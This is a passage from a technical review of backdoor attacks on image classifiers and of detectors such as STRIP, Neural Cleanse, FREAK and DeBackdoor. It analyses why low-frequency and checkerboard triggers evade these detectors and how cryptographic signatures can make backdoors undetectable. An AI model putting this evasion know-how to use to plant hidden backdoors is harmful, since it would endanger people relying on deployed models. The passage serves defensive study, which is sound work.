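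The detector caught nearly all the images carrying FIBA's trigger, even though that trigger is low-frequency. The version in this test was extremely strong, changing road-sign pictures by about 47 grey levels, compared with 8 in Qiao and colleagues' experiments. Changes that large push many pixels past black or white, and cutting them off at the limit creates sharp edges, which the detector may have responded to.

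WaNet escapes for a different reason. Its warping adds nothing to the picture, whereas all the defender's practice examples had something added.

### The slope of the spectrum

Liu and colleagues also propose a detector of their own for attacks like LADDER. In natural pictures, the strength of the waves falls roughly as a power of the frequency. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this gives a straight line:

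$$\log M(f) \approx s\,\log f + c .$$

To find the slope $s$, the defender takes the DCT of each colour channel and squares the coefficients. $M(f)$ is the average of the squared coefficients at distance $f$ from the top-left corner of the grid, over all three channels. The defender then fits a line to the points. A trigger with extra high-frequency energy raises the right-hand end of the line, which makes the slope less steep.

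Liu and colleagues measured the slope on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures for each attack. Clean pictures had the steepest average slope, and they call the slope "a feasible indicator to distinguish poisoned data". They report averages and standard deviations but no detection rates. If the slopes follow a bell curve, the area under the curve (AUC) can be calculated from their figures. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered picture has a flatter slope than a randomly chosen clean one:

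$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_t-\mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_c^2}}\right).$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\mu_c$ are the average slopes of triggered and clean pictures, $\sigma_t$ and $\sigma_c$ are the standard deviations, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUC is 0.5 for a detector that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one.

| Pictures | Average slope | Standard deviation | AUC |
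| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | −1.892 | 0.381 | |
| SIG | −1.592 | 0.365 | 0.72 |
| BadNets | −1.688 | 0.380 | 0.65 |
| Blend | −1.760 | 0.351 | 0.60 |
| FIBA | −1.783 | 0.346 | 0.58 |
| FTrojan | −1.824 | 0.359 | 0.55 |
| LADDER | −1.824 | 0.380 | 0.55 |

For LADDER, the average slopes of clean and triggered pictures differ by 0.068, while the slopes of individual pictures vary by 0.38. The AUC of 0.55 is barely better than chance. A threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean pictures would catch about 7% of LADDER's triggered pictures. FTrojan evades this test at least as well, even though its two bright spots are obvious in the averaged spectrum, because the slope reduces about a thousand coefficients per channel to a single number.

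Averaging over a batch reduces the natural variation. With $n$ pictures, the standard deviation of the average slope is $0.38/\sqrt{n}$. To catch 95% of triggered batches with 5% false alarms, the defender would need

$$n \approx \left(\frac{3.29\times 0.381}{0.068}\right)^{2} \approx 340$$

pictures, all carrying the trigger. If only a tenth of the batch carried it, the shift would be ten times smaller and the defender would need about 34,000 pictures. An attacker may need to submit only one. The defender would also have to know the clean average very precisely, since a new camera or a week of fog could easily move it by more than 0.068.

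LADDER's trigger adds energy at low frequencies, which should raise the left-hand end of the line and make the slope steeper, but the measured slope is flatter. Rounding or clipping the altered pictures could have added a little high-frequency noise. In that case, the detector would be responding to how the researchers processed the pictures, and it might also flag clean pictures that someone had edited and saved again. Measuring the slope of clean pictures after the same rounding and clipping would settle this.

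### Which frequencies the model responds to

The spectrum of a picture says nothing about how the model uses it. Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Don't FREAK Out*, look for triggers in the model's sensitivity to each frequency. Their detector, FREAK, works as follows:

1. The defender takes the Fourier transform of a picture and calculates how strongly the score of the predicted class depends on the amplitude of each wave. This is a gradient, so the defender needs the model's parameters.
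2. The defender marks the 5,000 waves with the largest gradients, which gives a map of the frequencies that matter most for that picture.
3. Averaging the maps of 32 clean pictures gives a reference. The defender measures how far the maps of another 128 clean pictures lie from it and fits a bell curve to the distances.
4. An incoming picture raises an alarm if its distance from the reference is sufficiently unlikely under that curve.

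A trigger that is too faint to notice in the spectrum can therefore still be detected, as long as it changes which frequencies the model relies on. The results are for ImageNet images.

| Attack | Triggered pictures caught | Clean pictures flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FTrojan | 100% | 1.39% |
| BadNets | 96.60% | 2.73% |
| FIBA | 90.15% | 5.31% |
| SIG | 84.51% | 4.74% |
| Blend | 9.11% | 3.91% |
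| WaNet | 2.34% | 1.95% |

FIBA is the only attack here that deliberately confines its trigger to low frequencies, and FREAK detects it somewhat less well than it detects FTrojan. Hammoud and colleagues explain that a model without a backdoor already relies on low frequencies, so a low-frequency trigger changes the map less. With a stricter threshold, FREAK flagged 1.25% of clean images but caught only 65% of the images carrying FIBA's trigger.

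LFBA and LADDER appeared after FREAK, and FIBA is an imperfect stand-in for them. FIBA's trigger changed these pictures by about 16 grey levels, roughly ten times as much as LFBA's does on CIFAR-10. FTrojan's trigger used just two waves and changed the pictures by only about 1.5 grey levels, but FREAK caught every one, so being faint and confined to a few waves evidently doesn't protect a trigger from FREAK. If LFBA and LADDER do escape FREAK, the likely reason is where their waves lie in the spectrum.

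FREAK did much worse against the fine checkerboard pattern, which should be easy to detect because it has the highest possible frequency. *Checkerboard* reports that FREAK caught 49.05% of triggered CIFAR-10 pictures and wrongly flagged 13.86% of clean ones. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 incoming pictures carried the trigger, FREAK would catch about 49 of them and raise about 1,370 false alarms. On the 100-class subset of ImageNet, it caught 30.08% of triggered pictures and wrongly flagged 6.79% of clean ones.

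The paper's explanation is the trigger's low amplitude. That is hard to reconcile with FTrojan, since the checkerboard changes every pixel by 10 or 16 grey levels. The poison rate may matter more. Hammoud and colleagues poisoned 5% or 10% of the training data (they give both figures), while the *Checkerboard* attacker poisoned 0.04% of CIFAR-10 and 0.4% of the ImageNet subset. A model that has seen the trigger so rarely may rely on it less. The defender also has to choose new settings for CIFAR-10, because its images have only 3,072 values and therefore fewer than 5,000 waves to mark.

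### Where the model looks

Grad-CAM can also serve as a defence. If a patch in one corner causes the classifier's prediction, the heatmap should highlight that corner, and a defender can cover the highlighted region to see whether the prediction changes. Qiao and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Yin and colleagues (for 3S-Attack) all show heatmaps that look much the same with and without their triggers. However, these are only example images, and none of the three papers counts how often the defence fails.

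The failure is unsurprising for LFBA and LADDER, whose triggers are waves spread over the whole image. A heatmap cannot locate the trigger because no single region contains it, and covering part of the image leaves the rest of the wave in place. The assumption that a trigger has a location is also false for high-frequency waves.

### STRIP and the stability of a prediction

Because a backdoor has to work on any picture, a defender may be able to detect its trigger without knowing what it looks like. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) overlays other pictures on the incoming one and checks how much the model's predictions vary. Blending a clean picture of a frog with a truck, a ship or a cat should produce varied and uncertain predictions, but if the frog picture carries a strong trigger, the model should keep predicting the attacker's target class, such as "horse".

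The defender makes $N$ blends, each with a different clean picture, and calculates the average entropy of the model's predictions:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k} p_{nk}\log_2 p_{nk},$$

where $p_{nk}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$ for blend $n$. With ten classes, a model that considers them all equally likely has an entropy of 3.32 bits. A model that gives 99% to one class and divides the rest evenly has an entropy of about 0.11 bits. The defender measures clean pictures first, sets a threshold near the bottom of their range, and rejects any picture whose entropy falls below it. The method needs the model's scores but not its parameters, and every incoming picture costs $N$ extra classifications.

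*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) tested an attack with a visible patch and found that the entropy of triggered pictures clustered near zero, as STRIP predicts. LFBA's pictures had almost the same entropy distribution as clean ones, and Qiao and colleagues describe the two as almost indistinguishable on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues report nearly complete overlap for LADDER on CIFAR-10, road signs and house numbers. Yin and colleagues found that STRIP separated BadNets pictures from clean ones but not 3S-Attack's. This evidence is better than the averaged heatmaps because it compares whole distributions of individual pictures. With this much overlap, any threshold that caught most of the triggered pictures would also reject most of the clean ones.

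Liu and colleagues explain that overlaying another picture destroys the low-frequency components that contain the trigger. That overstates the effect. The DCT is linear, so if the blend is an equal mixture, each coefficient becomes

$$\tfrac12\,(X+\delta+Z) = \tfrac12\,(X+Z) + \tfrac12\,\delta ,$$

where $X$ comes from the original picture, $Z$ from the overlaid one and $\delta$ is the trigger. The trigger is still there at half strength. Natural variation also shrinks, to about 71% of its usual size when the two pictures are independent. Relative to that variation, the trigger loses about 30% of its strength. A bright patch can lose that much and still work, but LFBA and LADDER deliberately make their triggers about as faint as the model can reliably learn, which leaves little to spare.

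If this explanation is right, the attack evades STRIP largely because its trigger is faint. Making the trigger stronger at test time helps it survive compression, as it did for the coarse checkerboard, but also makes it more likely to survive STRIP's blending and be detected. Measuring STRIP's detection rate while increasing the strength of LADDER's trigger would show how much the attacker can strengthen it before detection becomes likely.

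An attacker can also try to train the model to defeat STRIP. The STRIP researchers proposed one method, which adds blended pictures with random labels to the poisoned data. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* points out that this leaves entropies abnormally high, which a defender could notice. The paper instead adjusts the training so that clean and triggered pictures have matching entropies. This requires control of training, which a black-box poisoner does not have.

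### Choosing a better disturbance

Blending is poorly suited to detecting low-frequency triggers because the overlaid picture adds strong low-frequency content of its own. Newer detectors also test whether predictions are stable, but they use other disturbances. SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values and checks whether the prediction stays the same. IBD-PSC scales up some of the model's parameters instead. TeCo applies several kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and compression, and looks for pictures whose predictions withstand some kinds much better than others.

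The filtering experiments on CIFAR-10 give a rough idea of how well such tests might work against LFBA. TeCo's assumption fits BadNets well, since the BadNets patch mostly survived JPEG compression but not a Gaussian blur. LFBA's trigger mostly survived both, so TeCo would have less of a difference to detect.

Testing whether an image's label survives blurring looks more promising. The 5 by 5 Gaussian blur hardly affected LFBA's ASR but lowered clean accuracy by 39 percentage points, so at least 39% of clean images must have changed label. Flagging every image whose label stays the same would catch about 97% of the triggered ones, but it could also flag up to 61% of the clean ones. That is too many for the blur test to work as a detector on its own, though a defender could combine it with other distortions. JPEG compression at quality 50 would be a poor choice, because it left clean accuracy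 and ASR both at about 76%.

An attacker cannot easily design a trigger that avoids both detection and removal by blurring. If the trigger survives blurring better than the picture's own content, the model's answer stays unusually stable, which can reveal the trigger. If it does not survive, the defender can remove it by blurring the image.

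## Finding the backdoor in the training data or the model

Filters and input detectors deal with one picture at a time and leave the backdoor in the model. A defender can act earlier by finding the poisoned pictures during training or repairing the finished model. The victim of LFBA or LADDER has the training data and the model's parameters, and fully controls training. With this access, several defences stop a trigger that survives blurring.

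### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao, Shan and colleagues, 2019) tries to rebuild the trigger from the model. The defender picks a class, such as "horse", and uses gradients to look for the smallest patch that makes the model classify clean pictures as horses. With a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$ that sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, the search minimises

$$\sum_{x} \ell\big(y_t,\, f_\theta(x\cdot(1-m)+t\cdot m)\big) \;+\; \lambda\sum_i m_i .$$

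The first term is small when the patch works. The second adds up the mask over all the pixels, so it favours a patch that covers few of them. The defender repeats the search for every class. In a clean model, all classes should need patches of roughly similar size. If the model has a sticker backdoor, the target class needs only a patch like the sticker.

To decide whether one class stands out, the defender calculates an anomaly index from the mask sizes $L_k$:

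$$\frac{|L_k-\text{median}(L)|}{1.4826\times\text{median}_j\,|L_j-\text{median}(L)|}.$$

Suppose nine classes need masks of size 36, 37 and so on up to 44, and the tenth needs only 9. The tenth class has an index of about 8. An index above 2 for an unusually small mask marks the model as backdoored.

Qiao and colleagues found that the Neural Cleanse index stayed below 2 for LFBA on all five of their datasets, and Liu and colleagues report the same for LADDER. The fine pattern in *Checkerboard* also escaped detection, with an index of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 1.12 on the ImageNet subset. All three papers give much the same reason: Neural Cleanse looks for small patches, and these triggers change the whole picture slightly.

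This reason applies better to the checkerboard than to LADDER. To move a mid-grey pixel by 10 grey levels towards black or white, the mask needs a value of about 0.08. Over 1,024 pixels, that gives a mask size of about 80, roughly the same as an opaque 9 by 9 patch. LADDER's trigger changes pixels by only about 1.5 grey levels, so its mask would have a size of about 12, slightly more than the 9 of an opaque 3 by 3 sticker. If the search found that mask, the target class would probably stand out.

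The search is therefore more likely to be the problem. The penalty is the same for one opaque pixel as for 100 pixels covered at 1%, so nothing pushes the search toward spread-out changes. It can easily settle on a small patch that happens to produce the target class, as it would in a clean model, and never reach the smooth wave.

Neither Qiao and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues confirm that their version of Neural Cleanse works by reporting the index for a BadNets model in the same test. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) gives detection rates over many models, most of them taken from an earlier study. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse caught 90% of models with a patch trigger and 70% of those with a blended one, without false alarms. On road signs, it caught every model of both kinds. Blended triggers cover the whole picture, so spreading a trigger out is evidently not enough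 to escape detection, and the trigger may also have to be faint.

Neural Cleanse did much worse when the trigger was a photographic filter (it detected 13% of CIFAR-10 models) or a patch that worked only on pictures from one class (7%). It searches for a single patch that works on every picture, so it can miss a patch that works only on one class.

### Fine-pruning

A network may store a backdoor in neurons that are mostly inactive on ordinary pictures. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) tries to remove those neurons. The defender measures how active each neuron in the last convolutional layer is on clean pictures and deletes the least active ones first. An attacker can make the backdoor share neurons with ordinary features, and pruning alone does not remove such a backdoor, so the defender then trains the remaining network on clean pictures.

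Qiao and colleagues pruned models backdoored with LFBA for CIFAR-10, road signs and Tiny-ImageNet. The attack success rate (ASR) did not decline and always exceeded clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that pruning models backdoored with LADDER reduced clean accuracy faster than ASR.

Comparing ASR with clean accuracy is a weak test. Clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet starts at about 54%, so the ASR could fall from 99.9% to 60% and still be higher. A better test is whether any amount of pruning lowers the ASR while leaving the model usable, and in these experiments none did. Liu and colleagues also note that the backdoor still works at the end of pruning, when clean accuracy is almost zero. This is weak evidence because a model with no neurons left in the pruned layer assigns every image to the same class, so its ASR is 100% if that class is the attacker's target and zero otherwise.

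Both papers describe only the pruning, so they don't show what retraining on clean pictures would have added. Retraining did almost nothing against the fine checkerboard. *Checkerboard* reports an ASR of 94.81% on CIFAR-10 after FT-SAM, which retrains the model on a small clean set and restrains neurons with unusually large weights. LADDER was easier to remove.

### Six newer defences against LADDER

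In an appendix, Liu and colleagues test LADDER on CIFAR-10 against six more recent defences. Three of them change how the victim trains the model:

- ASD keeps dividing the training pictures into a trusted pool and a suspect pool, and uses only the labels in the trusted pool.
- CBD first trains a model that mainly picks up the backdoor, then trains a second model to rely on features that are statistically independent of the first one's.
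- DBD learns to represent the pictures without using their labels, then trains a classifier on these representations, keeps the pictures whose labels seem credible, and fine-tunes the model.

The other three start from a finished model:

- FIP retrains it on clean pictures, guided by the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the predictions are to each parameter.
- MOTH adds a training step that pushes the classes further apart, so that only a larger change can move a picture from one class to another.
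- MM-BD looks for a class whose score can exceed all the others by an unusually wide margin. It also has a repair step that limits how strongly neurons can respond.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, before and after | LADDER's ASR, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASD | 93.8%, 92.4% | 99.9%, 25.0% |
| CBD | 85.3%, 86.6% | 97.5%, 5.2% |
| DBD | 94.1%, 90.9% | 100.0%, 0.0% |
| FIP | 93.6%, 90.4% | 99.0%, 10.4% |
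| MOTH | 93.3%, 90.1% | 98.3%, 0.8% |
| MM-BD | 91.0%, 87.8% | 99.4%, 94.9% |

Five of the six defences reduced the ASR to 25% or less, and none lowered clean accuracy by more than 3.2 percentage points. The 5 by 5 Gaussian blur lowered the accuracy of a LADDER model by more than 30 points and still left the ASR at 94%. These defences are far better than filtering for a victim who controls training.

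The trigger still causes the ASR that remains under FIP and ASD. ASR evidently excludes pictures that already belong to the target class, since another attack in the FIP test fell to 0.4%. An unpoisoned model with 90% accuracy would therefore score about 1%, and LADDER's 10.4% under FIP is roughly ten times that. Under ASD, the trigger still works on one picture in four, which could be enough for an attacker who can try several pictures.

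#### How the other attacks did

The next table gives each attack's remaining ASR. Narcissus-D is Liu and colleagues' version of a clean-label attack, with false labels added. HCB's trigger works only on pictures that have some harmless feature, such as a smile, and BELT trains the model to respond only to an exact copy of the trigger. Liu and colleagues did not test HCB or BELT against the first three defences.

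| Attack | ASD | CBD | DBD | FIP | MOTH | MM-BD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| Blend | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 82.5% | 10.8% |
| WaNet | 1.7% | 4.2% | 0.4% | 2.4% | 14.0% | 8.7% |
| SIG | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 65.8% | 82.2% |
| DUBA | 4.0% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 8.8% | 0.4% | 98.0% |
| Narcissus-D | 0.0% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 9.9% | 9.8% | 98.3% |
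| HCB | | | | 15.3% | 0.0% | 12.4% |
| BELT | | | | 10.8% | 100.0% | 10.2% |
| LADDER | 25.0% | 5.2% | 0.0% | 10.4% | 0.8% | 94.9% |

LADDER clearly does better than the other attacks only under ASD. Under CBD, it leads DUBA by 0.2 percentage points, or 18 pictures out of 9,000, too small a difference to mean anything. LADDER is one of the easier attacks for MOTH to stop. MOTH almost completely removes its backdoor but leaves those of Blend, SIG and BELT largely working.

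#### Why LADDER fails

Liu and colleagues attribute the ASD result to the trigger's faintness, which makes a poisoned image more likely to end up in the trusted pool. That is plausible, since LADDER has the smallest trigger in the table and the highest ASR under ASD.

The paper's explanation of why DBD works is less convincing. It says that DBD's "fine-pruning process" gradually erases a weak trigger, but DBD as the paper describes it fine-tunes the model without pruning it. DBD also cut the success rate of every other attack to 1.7% or less, including BadNets, whose trigger is about eight times as large, so the trigger's weakness can't be the main reason. A better explanation is that DBD ignores the labels at first, and the false labels tie the trigger to the target class. The text also puts the loss of clean accuracy at roughly 12%, but the table shows a drop of 3.2 points.

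For defences applied to finished models, Liu and colleagues write that MM-BD and MOTH can detect and mitigate LADDER because they have full access to the model and the data. But their table shows that MM-BD left an attack success rate of 94.9%, so they may have meant FIP instead of MM-BD. Full access doesn't explain the MOTH result either, because MOTH had the same access when it failed against BELT. Trigger size doesn't explain it either. Large triggers should survive MOTH better, and SIG and BELT do have large triggers, but so does HCB, whose attack success rate fell to zero.

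Detecting a backdoor doesn't change how a model classifies pictures, so the 94.9% reported for MM-BD must come from the repair step. Liu and colleagues don't report whether MM-BD flagged the model. If it did, the developer could simply discard the model.

*Checkerboard* reports that MM-BD did not detect the paper's own trigger on CIFAR-10 or the ImageNet subset. MM-BD compares the widest class margin with those of the other classes and flags the model if the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value was 0.99 on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the target class had a margin of 5.03, well within the range of 4.73 to 5.96 for the other classes.

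Liu and colleagues accept that LADDER is weaker against defenders with full access. They suggest adding a fourth score to the search to make the victim model's internal representations of triggered and clean pictures more alike. That would require access to the model, so the attack would no longer be black-box.

#### Poisoning fewer pictures

An attacker may get past training-data defences by altering fewer pictures. The attacker in *Checkerboard* poisoned only 20 CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with LADDER's 2,500, and left their labels correct. The defences that inspect training data nearly all failed:

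- ABL sets aside the pictures that the model learns fastest and then tries to unlearn them. It left an ASR of 97.63%.
- ESTI splits the data into clean and suspect parts, much as ASD does. It left an ASR of 97.23%.
- Spectral Signatures removes pictures with unusual internal representations. It caught none of the poisoned pictures and discarded 15% of the clean ones.
- PoisonSpot tracks how each picture influences training. It caught 5% of the poisoned pictures, which is one picture out of 20, and flagged about 74% of the clean ones.

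These results come from a different kind of trigger with correct labels, so they don't isolate the effect of the poison rate. LFBA's attacker couldn't simply copy the approach, because a low-frequency trigger needs more poisoned images, which gives the defender more to find.

### DeBackdoor: searching with queries alone

Popovic and colleagues consider a developer who must decide whether to trust a finished model before putting it into a product such as a self-driving car. The developer has only a few clean pictures and can only send the model inputs and read its scores.

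AEVA, published in 2021, was one of the first detectors for this situation. It works with even less information, using only the class the model predicts. Like Neural Cleanse, it looks for one class that stands out from the rest. According to Popovic and colleagues, AEVA assumes a patch trigger with a single target class, and it did little better than chance on models backdoored with WaNet's warping.

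#### Templates and score

DeBackdoor starts from a list of templates, each describing a broad family of triggers. The patch template covers patches of any position, size and pattern. The blended template allows a faint change to every pixel, and the warping template uses a small grid of numbers to describe how the image is distorted. For invisible noise, such as the triggers of the LIRA attack, the developer uses the blended template with a tighter limit on the strength of the change.

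For each template and each target class, the developer uses simulated annealing to search for the trigger that works best on the suspect model. Unlike LFBA's search, this one involves no training, so testing a candidate takes only a few queries.

The ASR itself is a poor guide for this search. With 32 test pictures, it can change only in steps of about 3 percentage points, so most small improvements to a trigger leave it unchanged. DeBackdoor replaces it with a smooth version, called continuous ASR or cASR:

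$$\text{cASR} = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\, d(x)}}, \qquad d(x) = p_t(x') - \max_{k\neq t}\, p_k(x').$$

Here $b$ is the number of test pictures, $p_t(x')$ is the probability of the target class for the triggered picture, and $\lambda$ sets how sharply the score rises. The developer declares the model backdoored if the cASR for any class exceeds 95%.

The program can't be using exactly the published formula and settings. A difference between two probabilities is never more than 1, so with the $\lambda$ of 0.6 that Popovic and colleagues recommend, the cASR could not exceed $1/(1+e^{-0.6})$, or about 65%, yet they report values of 99.9%. The program may use the model's raw scores, whose differences have no such limit. This would need no extra access, because a developer can calculate those differences from the logarithms of the probabilities.

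The default search takes 10,000 steps with 32 pictures each, or 320,000 classifications per class. On one graphics card, searching for a patch in a CIFAR-10 model took about a minute per class, so a developer with a copy of the model needs little computing time. Searching a 1,000-class model through a paid online service would take 320 million queries.

#### Results

Popovic and colleagues tested DeBackdoor on 2,000 models from the public Trojan Detection Challenge and report that it beat all 39 entries. Its area under the curve (AUC) was a perfect 1 for blended triggers on all four datasets and for patches on three of them, but 0.9 for patches on MNIST, where the triggers could be as large as 10 by 10 pixels. A patch that size can turn one digit into another, so the search found working triggers in clean models too. All the wrong guesses about the target class in this test were for the digit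 8, which is easy to make out of other digits.

The AUC was also 1 for WaNet and LIRA. But an AUC of 1 only means that some threshold separates backdoored models from clean ones, and the developer has to choose one without examples. For LIRA, the average cASR of the backdoored models was 75.0% on CIFAR-10 and 93.4% on road signs, both below the 95% threshold. When the attack used a different target for each class, the averages were 67.8% and 59.3%. A developer using the 95% threshold would have missed many of these models, even though clean models averaged only 10% to 16%.

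Lowering the threshold for every template would cause false alarms elsewhere. In the WaNet test, clean models averaged up to 48%, and large patches on MNIST brought some clean models close to 100%. The developer would need a separate threshold for each template and dataset, and would normally need known clean models to set it.

DeBackdoor doesn't distinguish implanted triggers from those that occur in models nobody tampered with. Popovic and colleagues argue that a trigger with a high ASR is a vulnerability whether or not anyone implanted it. That is reasonable for deciding whether to use a model, but a positive result doesn't prove tampering. The patch that Tao and colleagues found in an ordinary ImageNet model had an ASR of 93.8%, just below DeBackdoor's threshold.

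#### The checkerboard

*Checkerboard* tested its own models with DeBackdoor, using DeBackdoor's template for invisible noise. For the true target class, the best trigger DeBackdoor rebuilt had a cASR of 7% on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on the ImageNet subset, compared with ASRs of 95.72% and 83.76% for the real trigger. Both cASRs are below the usual threshold, which the paper gives as 90%, and would also be below a threshold of 95%.

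The explanation in *Checkerboard* is that a search without gradients can't reconstruct such a fine pattern over the whole picture. This is plausible, because a random pattern of 3,072 values barely resembles a checkerboard, and correcting a single value improves the match only slightly. But LIRA's triggers are also faint noise, and DeBackdoor did find something in those models. Popovic and colleagues think LIRA's training accidentally makes the model respond to many other noise triggers, which gives the search more to find. A model whose training data included only 20 poisoned pictures may respond to little besides the checkerboard.

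The 7% for the backdoored model is also oddly low, since clean CIFAR-10 models averaged 15.8% in Popovic and colleagues' own LIRA test. The two teams may have used different limits on trigger strength or different numbers of steps. Running DeBackdoor on a LIRA model with the settings from *Checkerboard* would show whether the search was working properly.

Popovic and colleagues compare DeBackdoor to antivirus software, which can miss a new threat until someone adds it to the list of known threats. A checkerboard template would need only the size of the squares and the strength of the pattern, so the search would be trivial. A template for LFBA and LADDER would be harder but still manageable. It could restrict the search to about 564 low-frequency coefficients over three colour channels, instead of 3,072 pixel values, and change only a few of them. Popovic and colleagues did not test either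 LFBA or LADDER.

### Backdoors that queries cannot find

Better search methods can't find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that an attacker can build a backdoor that no practical amount of querying will reveal.

Their construction uses a digital signature, the method that software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. The attacker takes an honest model $f$ and adds a check:

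$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature,}\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To use the backdoor, the attacker computes a signature for a picture and hides it in changes too small to notice, for example in the last bit of some pixel values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 such values and a common type of signature is 512 bits long, so the signature fits easily. A defender without the key gets the same outputs from $\tilde f$ as from $f$ on any picture, ordinary or altered, unless they forge a signature.

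DeBackdoor assumes that every backdoor has a trigger with a high ASR and that a long enough search will find it. The signature is different for each picture, so there is no single pattern to find. Popovic and colleagues also point out that simulated annealing provably reaches the best solution eventually, but the proof does not guarantee this within a practical amount of time.

Goldwasser and colleagues' result assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which cryptographers generally believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that the defender has limited computing time, since unlimited time would be enough to forge a signature, and cannot read the parameters, where the added check would be visible. For certain simple types of model, Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that stay hidden from someone who can read every parameter, but these need further assumptions about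 which mathematical problems are hard.

The proof applies only when the attacker builds the model. A black-box attacker, who only poisons data, can't add a signature check, and ordinary training on altered pictures is very unlikely to produce one. The proof therefore doesn't cover LFBA and LADDER, which each use one fixed trigger that a search could in principle find. A signature hidden in the last bits would also be far more fragile than their triggers, because blurring or JPEG compression changes those bits and one wrong bit makes the signature invalid.

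## What laboratory tests of evasion show

LADDER's trigger evades Neural Cleanse and STRIP, but the training defences CBD and DBD almost remove its backdoor. Whether the attack evades defences therefore depends on which ones researchers test and under what conditions.

### What counts as evading a defence

A trigger fully evades a detector if the detector does no better than flagging pictures at random, which means its true positive rate (the share of triggered pictures it flags) is no higher than its false positive rate (the share of clean pictures it flags). Partial evasion needs a stated limit, such as "the detector catches under 20% of triggered pictures while flagging 5% of clean ones".

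Filters and repairs raise no alarms, so the test has to be the attack success rate (ASR) that remains. If $D$ is the defence, $f_b$ the backdoored model and $f_0$ an otherwise identical model trained on clean data, the effect that survives is

$$\text{ASR}\big(D(f_b)\big) - \text{ASR}\big(D(f_0)\big).$$

The trigger evades the defence if this difference stays above a stated level while clean accuracy remains acceptable. A claim of evasion should also specify the dataset, architecture and poison rate, since each can change the result, and whether the defender is adaptive. An attacker can also be adaptive, by designing the attack around a known defence.

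The same trigger can easily be judged to evade a defense or to fail, depending on the success threshold and how many images are tested together. The ASD defense left LADDER with an attack success rate of 25%, which counts as evasion if the attack must stay above 10% but as failure if it must stay above 50%. The slope of the spectrum rarely reveals a single LADDER image, but at the same false positive rate it would reveal most batches of 340.

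### How researchers test defences

In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of critical survey), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) examined how researchers evaluate backdoor defences. They recorded the datasets, models, attacks, poison rates and assumptions in 183 papers published between 2018 and 2025. All but two of the papers came from nine leading conferences on AI and security. They added the other two, STRIP and Fine-Pruning, because so many other papers use them for comparison.

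The review's best-known figure is the share of defences tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Its introduction says that researchers evaluated over 73% of defences on these datasets, while its conclusion says "only" on them. The introduction's version is more likely to be right, because the review also found that papers most often use three datasets. About 20% of the papers use ImageNet-1K, which has over a million pictures in 1,000 classes. About 58% consider an adaptive attacker, and only nine of the 183 papers report any measure of how stealthy the attacks were.

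Abad and colleagues then ran 16 of the defences themselves against BadNets, Blend, WaNet, AdvDoor and the clean-label attack Narcissus. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, with four architectures and poison rates from 0.5% to 20%. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift worked well. It acts before training, and it cut the ASR to 1% or less while keeping clean accuracy between about 66% and 80%. The other defences left the backdoor working, reduced clean accuracy to almost nothing, or failed to finish. But Metasift was among the worst on CIFAR-100, where it left models about 12% accurate, so success on a harder dataset does not guarantee success on an easier one.

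This table gives the average ASR that remained on CIFAR-100 at each poison rate. NAD retrains the backdoored model using a teacher model, and PDB acts during training.

| Defence | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 20% | Clean accuracy at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spectral Signatures | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% | 55.0% |
| SCALE-UP | 48.6% | 62.4% | 78.0% | 84.3% | 61.2% |
| Metasift | 8.3% | 22.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% | 12.2% |
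| NAD | 32.0% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 25.0% | 61.8% |
| PDB | 34.3% | 36.7% | 22.0% | 20.7% | 62.2% |

More poison makes the attacks themselves stronger, so a rise in these averages across a row doesn't prove that the defence got worse. The mix of attacks also changes. Narcissus is a clean-label attack, so it can poison only images in the target class, which is 1% of CIFAR-100. The averages for the last two poison rates therefore can't include it. That probably explains why NAD and PDB seem to improve at 5%, since both almost eliminated the simpler triggers and Narcissus was one of the hardest to remove.

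Abad and colleagues also repeated one BadNets experiment ten times for each defence, and the ASR varied widely under more than half of the defences. Liu and colleagues give only one figure for LADDER under each of the newer defences, with no spread, so the 25% under ASD could be quite different in another run.

The re-tests are weaker evidence about adaptive attackers. *SoK* describes the attacks as adaptive in its introduction, but all five are standard published attacks that Abad and colleagues did not tailor to the defences. They also ran every defence at its default settings, and they accept that this probably made some defences look less effective than they are.

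None of the five attacks searches for a low-frequency trigger, so these results don't show how LFBA or LADDER would do on ImageNet-1K. They do suggest caution about which defences an attack has evaded, because testing a defence only against BadNets, or an attack only against old defences, makes it look strong. The named model and input defences that Qiao and colleagues report LFBA evading (Neural Cleanse, STRIP and Fine-Pruning) all date from 2018 or 2019. When Liu and colleagues tested LADDER against newer defences, most of those defences worked.

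### Backdoors that usually fail

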